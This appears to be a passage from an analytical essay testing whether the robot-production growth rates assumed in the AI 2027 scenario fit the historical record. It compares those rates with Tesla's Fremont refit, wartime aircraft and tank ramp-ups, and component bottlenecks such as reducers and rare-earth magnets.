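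Tesla's Fremont conversion is a useful test because it is close to what *AI 2027* describes. The refit took about five and a half months, from early May to October 21, 2026. Musk said the ramp to a million robots a year would take "at least another year," which the table lists as exactly 12 months.

| Case | Refit (months) | Ramp to full output (months) | Total (months) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
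| Tesla, on Musk's estimate | 5.5 | 12 | 17.5 | – |
| Ramp takes half as long | 5.5 | 6 | 11.5 | 1.5x |
| Ramp takes no time | 5.5 | 0 | 5.5 | 3.2x |
| Ramp takes no time and refit is faster | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 5x |

If the refit took as long as Tesla's, a superintelligence that solved every problem before the line started would make the project only about three times faster. A speedup of two or three times looks reachable with today's methods, but five times would need both a much quicker refit and a line that worked almost perfectly from the first day. If Musk's estimate is too optimistic, as his earlier ones were, the ramp will take longer and a superintelligence could save more time.

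The speedup also depends on whether design time is included. Tesla had already spent years designing Optimus, and counting three of them brings the human total to 53.5 months. A superintelligence that spent six months on design and testing, took as long as Tesla on the refit and needed no ramp would finish in 11.5 months, 4.7 times as fast.

Kokotajlo's own example, the six-month plan to refit factories to make about a million robots a year, implies a speedup of less than five times. The plan would reach Fremont's stated capacity about 2.9 times as fast as Musk expects. It would also be four times as fast as human managers, who Kokotajlo guesses would need two years to raise output from 10,000 to a million robots a year.

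Superintelligence would help less with later factories, because companies would be copying a design that already worked. Tesla's Shanghai plant was such a copy, and it took eight months to get from groundbreaking to trial production. A fivefold speed-up would have cut that to about seven weeks, well below the three to six months that *The AI Industrial Explosion* guesses for construction alone. So for new-build factories in China, a twofold speed-up is easier to defend than a fivefold one.

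### Is five times a lower bound?

Kokotajlo argued that about five times human speed should be the slowest case if superintelligence is involved at every level. He reasoned that Musk is one person thinking at human speed, and that his employees can't copy themselves. He added that any bottlenecks evidently aren't severe enough to stop SpaceX from outpacing Blue Origin. His fastest case was AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's story of a superintelligence that builds nanotechnology in something like a bathtub.

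This argument does support a speedup factor of at least one, because a superintelligence could always copy the best human plan and so should be at least as fast as the best human managers, as long as people cooperate. But the extra factor of five is an estimate, and the Fremont figures show how it could be too high no matter how intelligent the manager is. If the superintelligence invented new ways to build, such as much smaller machines or nanotechnology, the present physical minimums would no longer apply. Developing those methods would also take time, though, and nobody knows how much.

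### Ten to twenty years

By contrast, Lee estimated in the Asterisk discussion that it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to at least 100 million robots. His main example was Starship, whose delivery robots carry lunches along sidewalks at four miles an hour. When he visited the company six years earlier, the robots already worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still uncommon. He suspected that reliability, repairs and low profits had held it back.

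He applied the same reasoning to humanoids. He agreed that once production of a good robot is growing, its cost falls fairly predictably, but he thought it much harder to predict when the robot will be durable enough. If an elbow motor wears out after a week and the robot has to go back to the factory, it isn't worth buying, however many the factory can make.

Lee also worried about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that nobody has written down. He thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Cotra answered that companies would train AI systems on factory jobs that are profitable to automate, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error. She also thought that weak software held today's humanoid robots back more than weak bodies did.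 Lee conceded that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs.

His estimate of 10 to 20 years doesn't assume that a superintelligence runs the project. A twofold speedup would shorten it to 5 to 10 years, and a fivefold speedup to 2 to 4. Better management would help with some of the causes he lists, especially unreliable parts. Starship's thin profits are weak evidence of how profitable a robot that could replace a factory worker would be.

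### Objections to the build-out in *AI 2040*

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* names factory build times and regulations as reasons skeptics expect automation to take decades. Readers of *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's second scenario, raised similar doubts. One asked what would happen if investment collapsed for several years, if power or chip production stalled, or if capable robots arrived long after capable software. The reply, apparently from the AI Futures Project, accepted that such bottlenecks exist but said they aren't severe enough to prevent the growth in the scenario. It added that companies close to automating AI research are probably also close to robots that can build and run factories.

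A reader with experience of industrial plants disputed that link, writing that even generally intelligent people often can't do basic factory jobs without specialist knowledge, and that folding sheet metal is exceptionally hard for machine learning. The reader expected factories that built themselves to take years to get running even in an extremely aggressive case, mainly because of permits, raw materials and logistics. The reply about bottlenecks included no calculation for factories, so it doesn't resolve the disagreement. The reader's case for a long delay rests mostly on companies run by people, such as SpaceX, which is older than Facebook but took much longer to mature. Kokotajlo had used SpaceX as his example of speed. Both comparisons can be right, because a hardware company can be several times faster than its rivals and still need many years.

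## Do the assumed rates fit the historical record?

Humanoid robot output would have to double about every five weeks to reach a million a month by the end of 2028, as it does in the race ending of *AI 2027*. American tank and synthetic rubber production, the fastest wartime cases that Denain and Rivière list, doubled every five or six months. The table compares the scenarios and past ramp-ups on one scale and gives the starting output of each.

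| Case | Yearly output at the start | Period | Annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's guess for superintelligent management | 10,000 humanoids | 1 year | 100,000 |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, race ending, humanoids only | 320,000 | 6 months | 1,400 |
| The same, humanoids and robotic arms | 1.05 million | 6 months | 130 |
| Todd, converted car factories | 10,000 humanoids | 5 years | 10 |
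| US synthetic rubber | Almost none | Second World War | 4.7 |
| Denain and Rivière, from historical cases | 200,000 humanoids | 2028–2030 | 3.5–5.5 |
| US tanks | Very few | Second World War | 4.5 |
| Denain and Rivière, from factories and parts | 200,000 humanoids | 2028–2030 | 2.9–3.7 |
| Electric vehicles, China | 17,500 | 2013–2016 | 3.1 |
| BYD electric vehicles | 190,000 | 2020–2023 | 2.5 |
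| US military aircraft | 6,000 | 1940–1943 | 2.4 |
| Davidson and Hadshar, AI-directed human labour | All physical output | About 3 years | 2.2 |
| Davidson and Hadshar, stock of robots | Not stated | First doubling | 2 |
| Electric vehicles, China | 1.4 million | 2020–2023 | 1.9 |

The multipliers of 1,400 and 130 show what a six-month pace would amount to if it lasted a year, which the story doesn't claim.

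Denain and Rivière expect the humanoid industry to be producing about 200,000 robots a year at the end of 2027. BYD is the closest match in size, and its sales rose 16-fold in three years. American aircraft deliveries grew almost as fast after Roosevelt asked for 50,000 planes a year, from 450 in May 1940 to 7,015 in May 1943, according to *Aircraft and Equipment*. The same 16-fold growth would bring humanoid output to 3.2 million a year by the end of 2030. Even this comparison is a little generous, because BYD grew partly at its rivals' expense.

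Davidson and Hadshar's rates look ordinary beside these historical ramp-ups, but they apply to much more of the economy. China's electric car makers could double their output in a year because the steel mills and power stations that supplied them already existed. If the stock of robots kept doubling every year, the mills and power stations would eventually have to double too.

The sceptical estimate in Asterisk's discussion is that it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots. That isn't slow by historical standards either. If the count started at 10,000 good robots, it would have to multiply by 1.6 to 3.2 every year for a decade or more.

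### Testing *AI 2027*

Denain and Rivière assume that humanoid output will be doubling every nine months by the end of 2027. Six more months at that pace would bring it to about 320,000 a year in mid-2028, when the special economic zones appear in the story:

200,000 × 2^(6/9) ≈ 320,000

Output then has to grow about 38-fold by December. At the 2.8-fold annual growth that Denain and Rivière give for wartime fighters, six months would bring it to only about 530,000 a year, or 44,000 a month. If the whole wartime ramp ran five times faster, as Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest for factory conversion, the zones would fit two and a half years of growth into half a year:

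2.8^2.5 ≈ 13

320,000 × 13 ≈ 4.2 million a year

That is about 350,000 robots a month, roughly a third of the story's million.

Other wartime records give one lower estimate and one higher. Aircraft deliveries rose 10.7-fold in the 30 months after May 1940, which would mean 3.4 million robots a year. Airframe weight, from the yearly totals in *The Production Record*, rose roughly 20-fold in two and a half years, which would mean about 6 million.

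Whether fighter production offers a precedent for the full 38-fold rise depends almost entirely on the starting month. Monthly deliveries rose 36-fold in the 30 months from January 1940 to July 1942, from 28 to 1,010, but only 6.9-fold in the 30 months after December 1940, when factories delivered 264 fighters.

The next table shows how much the answer depends on the assumed speed-up. It uses the 2.8-fold wartime growth rate throughout.

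| Speed compared with the war | Years of wartime growth in 6 months | Humanoids a year by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.5 | 530,000 |
| 2 times | 1 | 900,000 |
| 3 times | 1.5 | 1.5 million |
| 5 times | 2.5 | 4.2 million |
| 7 times | 3.5 | 12 million |
| 10 times | 5 | 55 million |

A speed-up of two or three times, which looked reachable for Tesla's Fremont conversion, would leave output at about a tenth of the story's figure. Reaching that figure would take a speed-up of about seven times, even if growth never slowed. During the war growth did slow, and monthly aircraft deliveries peaked at 20 times their May 1940 level. Repeating the same ramp faster would therefore never produce a 38-fold increase in the number of planes, although it would in their weight.

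William Knudsen, the General Motors president who went to Washington in 1940 to organize war production, expected tooling to take 18 months and reaching peak output to take another 18, according to USO's *Detroit Defied Reality to Help Win World War II*. At five times that speed, the whole process would take a little over seven months. The zones have about six months, and they would spend more than half of that time installing tools.

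Looking at the supply of parts leads to a similar conclusion. Denain and Rivière forecast that reducer makers could supply enough reducers for about a million humanoids a year by 2028 without a surge in demand, and for 5 to 15 million by the end of 2030 with one. The surge itself would therefore multiply supply by 5 to 15 over three years. If reducer makers also moved five times faster, they could supply enough for roughly 4 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2028. That is close to the story's 12 million, but it requires grinder makers and gear inspectors to speed up as much as the planners do.

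The story fits much better if some of its unstated assumptions are different.

| Assumption | Yearly output when the ramp starts | Yearly output at the end of 2028, at five times wartime speed |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids only, ramp starts in July | 320,000 | 4.2 million |
| Humanoids double every 6 months until July | 860,000 | 11 million |
| Humanoids only, ramp starts in April | 250,000 | 12 million |
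| Humanoids and arms, ramp starts in July | 1.05 million | 14 million |
| Wheeled robots | 60 million | Target already passed |

The second row starts from the roughly 16,000 humanoids that makers shipped in the third quarter of 2026. It assumes that output returns to the doubling time of 2022–2025, but shipments have recently been doubling about every eight months.

An April start is enough because three extra months at five times wartime speed equal 15 months of wartime growth. The slowdown ending starts earlier, in February, but it projects a million robots a month by the middle of the year. The same calculation gives only about 150,000 a month by then, or 1.8 million a year.

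Including robotic arms closes the gap, but arm production has been growing about 9% a year. Fighter production was already growing 25% a year before the war, so arm makers would need a bigger jump in growth to reach the wartime rate. Counting wheeled robots would make the claim trivial.

A later start would help most. If the robot ramp were delayed by three years, like the AI Futures Project's date for automated AI research, it would start in mid-2031. By then there should be enough reducers for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, even without a surge. If makers were building that many, output would have to grow only four- to eightfold in six months, well within the 13-fold growth that the five-times assumption allows.

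### Ten to thirty million humanoids by 2030

Denain and Rivière work out what ordinary managers could do if demand surged at the end of 2027. Judging from historical cases, they project 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They don't print the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. With a nine-month doubling time, output doubles four times in three years, so 200,000 a year becomes 3.2 million without any surge. They then raise the annual multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2, and over three years this factor counts three times:

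3.2 million × 1.4³ ≈ 8.8 million

3.2 million × 2.2³ ≈ 34 million

The same method reproduces their range of 15 to 60 million for quadrupeds.

Because the factor is cubed, the choice of historical case matters a great deal. The next table applies the acceleration from each of their cases to humanoids. It also includes the lower fighter growth rate of 2.2 a year, based on official delivery figures.

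| Case | Acceleration | Humanoids a year by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| No surge in demand | 1.0 | 3.2 million |
| Drones, worldwide | 1.2 | 5.4 million |
| Soviet tanks | 1.4 | 9.7 million |
| Artillery shells, US and EU | 1.7 | 16 million |
| US tanks | 1.7 | 17 million |
| US fighters, official deliveries | 1.8 | 17 million |
| US fighters, Denain and Rivière's figure | 2.2 | 36 million |
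| US synthetic rubber | 4.7 | 320 million |

Drones and rubber fall outside the range of 1.4 to 2.2, which Denain and Rivière say covers only "the most comparable cases". Without rubber, their fighter figure is the only one that supports more than 17 million humanoids a year. Replacing that figure with official deliveries narrows the range of annual output to about 9 to 17 million.

A deeper problem is that the method multiplies a growth rate that is already very high. Fighter output was growing 25% a year before the war, so it had plenty of room to speed up. Humanoid output would already be growing 2.5-fold a year, and the method raises that to between 3.5- and 5.5-fold. If humanoid output instead grew at the wartime fighter rate of 2.8-fold a year, it would reach 4.4 million a year by the end of 2030. American tanks are the best evidence for the method. Their output was growing 2.6-fold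 a year before the war and still sped up to 4.5-fold, but it started from very few tanks.

Denain and Rivière get lower numbers when they look at factories and parts instead. They consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and several waves of factories open on schedule. More than 15 million a year would take unusual luck and probably robots with simple hands.

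Most of the difference comes from the first year, when companies would mostly be building capacity. If output kept its old pace through 2028 and the historical acceleration applied only in 2029 and 2030, the historical method would give about 6 to 15 million. The lower estimate of 5 to 10 million deserves more weight because it accounts for this delay and for the supply of reducers. Reaching it would still require faster growth than BYD's, from about the same starting output.

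### Which input would limit output, and when

In the first year after a surge, the number of finished factories would probably limit humanoid production. At 200,000 robots a year, makers would be well below the limit set by the supply of reducers, but new plants would take at least six months to build, even in China. Until those plants open, companies can add shifts to their existing lines.

Reed, Dickson and Hodge (1984) warn in *Resource Management*, a study of past American mobilizations written for the government's emergency agency, that a country that relies on running its existing lines harder can lose the time it needs to expand and convert factories. They found that existing capacity mattered much less in a major mobilization than the ability to add new capacity. In *AI 2027*, most of the zones' new capacity goes to building more capacity, which fits that finding but makes it harder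 to reach a million robots a month in the same half-year.

Reducers would probably become the bottleneck in the second year. If the first wave of factories could assemble several million robots a year, having reducers for only one million would leave most of the lines idle. The gear makers' rate of expansion would then depend on precision grinders. With delivery times of 14 months, a grinder ordered at the end of 2027 would arrive in early 2029, and the gear maker would still have to set it up and get customers to approve the gears.

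Raw materials would become a constraint later. At 3 kg per robot, the world's current output of rare-earth magnets could supply about 80 million humanoids a year. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't expect materials to run out even after that. They imagine that by the time the robot economy outgrows human mines, millions of superintelligences will have found new deposits and designed robots to mine the seabed. That may be right eventually, but opening new mines is slow.

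The order was different in the war, when machine tools ran short first, then aluminum, then skilled labor. The input that limited production could also change from one week to the next. Time's *Bottlenecks*, a report on steelmaking during the American build-up, describes mills at Youngstown, Ohio, cutting output because blast furnaces couldn't supply enough iron. Each increase in steel production revealed another weak point, from the pits that reheated ingots to the shears that cut the finished metal. Reed and colleagues conclude that shortages tend to spread through the whole economy if nobody deals with them quickly. A robot build-out would probably have many small shortages like these within the broader sequence.

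Several things could change the sequence itself:

- **Spare assembly capacity.** If Tesla's Fremont line and a few like it were working well before demand surged, reducers would be the binding input from the start.
- **Dexterous hands.** If they tripled the number of reducers in each robot, today's supply would be enough for only about 170,000 humanoids a year, less than the expected output at the end of 2027.
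- **Export controls.** An American ramp could run out of Chinese magnets before it ran out of factories.
- **Better management.** *The Production Record* quotes a study that named the time aircraft companies needed to build up their management as one of the main limits on wartime expansion. The industry also had an estimated 162,000 subcontractors to coordinate.

The last of these is the best historical argument for a large speed-up from superintelligence, because it would supply good managers. But if management stopped being a limit, companies would run into the shortage of reducers and grinders sooner.

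Ordinary factory labor is less likely to run short. Levenson reports that the aircraft industry stayed on schedule in 1944 while its workforce shrank 14% from its peak. Output per worker had risen so much that the companies needed fewer people.

### Are the historical cases a fair comparison?

Denain and Rivière looked for cases in which a sudden shock forced a rapid ramp-up, so their sample leaves out shocks that produced a slow one. During the Second World War, American aircraft output grew 2.4-fold a year from a base of 6,000 planes a year. The other big producers were Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union. Their output grew 1.4- to 1.8-fold a year in their best three-year stretches, from roughly comparable bases of 5,000 to 12,000 planes a year. These countries were motivated too, but they had less spare capacity, and some of their factories were being bombed. Averaging all five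 countries would give a much slower wartime rate than the American record alone.

America also had more time to prepare. Reed and colleagues point out that both world wars had been under way for more than two years before the United States joined. The humanoid industry also has a head start, since Chinese companies were already expanding quickly in 2026. But their factories are mostly designed for today's robots, while the zones in *AI 2027* build designs that are generations ahead.

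Governments ran most of the historical ramp-ups and could order whole industries to change what they made. Reed and colleagues found that companies are very reluctant to expand for a war that hasn't started unless someone promises to cover their costs. They also thought a successful mobilization needs a single authority to settle conflicts over resources. Comparing these ramp-ups with *AI 2027* is therefore fair, because in that scenario governments waive regulations and AI acts as central planner. The comparison is probably too favorable to Todd's scenario, in which private companies convert the world's car factories for profit.

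Wartime products weren't clearly simpler than humanoid robots. Artillery shells were, but a B-24 bomber still took 14,500 hours of labor in January 1944 at Consolidated's San Diego plant, then one of the most experienced in the country. At the staffing that Agility plans for RoboFab, a humanoid would take about 160 hours of assembly. The bomber figure includes subcontracted parts and the humanoid figure doesn't, but the gap is far too large for that to explain. Humanoids are difficult to build because they have dozens of small, precise joints, and making the gears takes grinding machines, which a country can't add just by hiring more workers.

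The incentives could be stronger than in any of these cases. America's wartime aircraft program cost almost $45 billion, about a quarter of the country's munitions spending. A robot that could replace a worker cheaply would have a market of billions of jobs, and Denain and Rivière think the resulting surge could be far larger in economic terms than any they studied. More money would let companies start more factories at once, order machines earlier and pay suppliers to take risks, but it would do less to shorten each step. Chinese solar companies, for example, faced a two-year polysilicon shortage despite high prices.

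Historical ramp-ups may also be too pessimistic a guide to the 2030s, because robots can help build factories, unlike fighters and electric cars. Denain and Rivière expect robots that build robots to speed up production after the first few waves, but this would add little to a ramp that lasts only six months. With a five-week doubling time, the zones in *AI 2027* would have made half of their robots in the last five weeks of 2028, too late for most of those to have helped build a factory.
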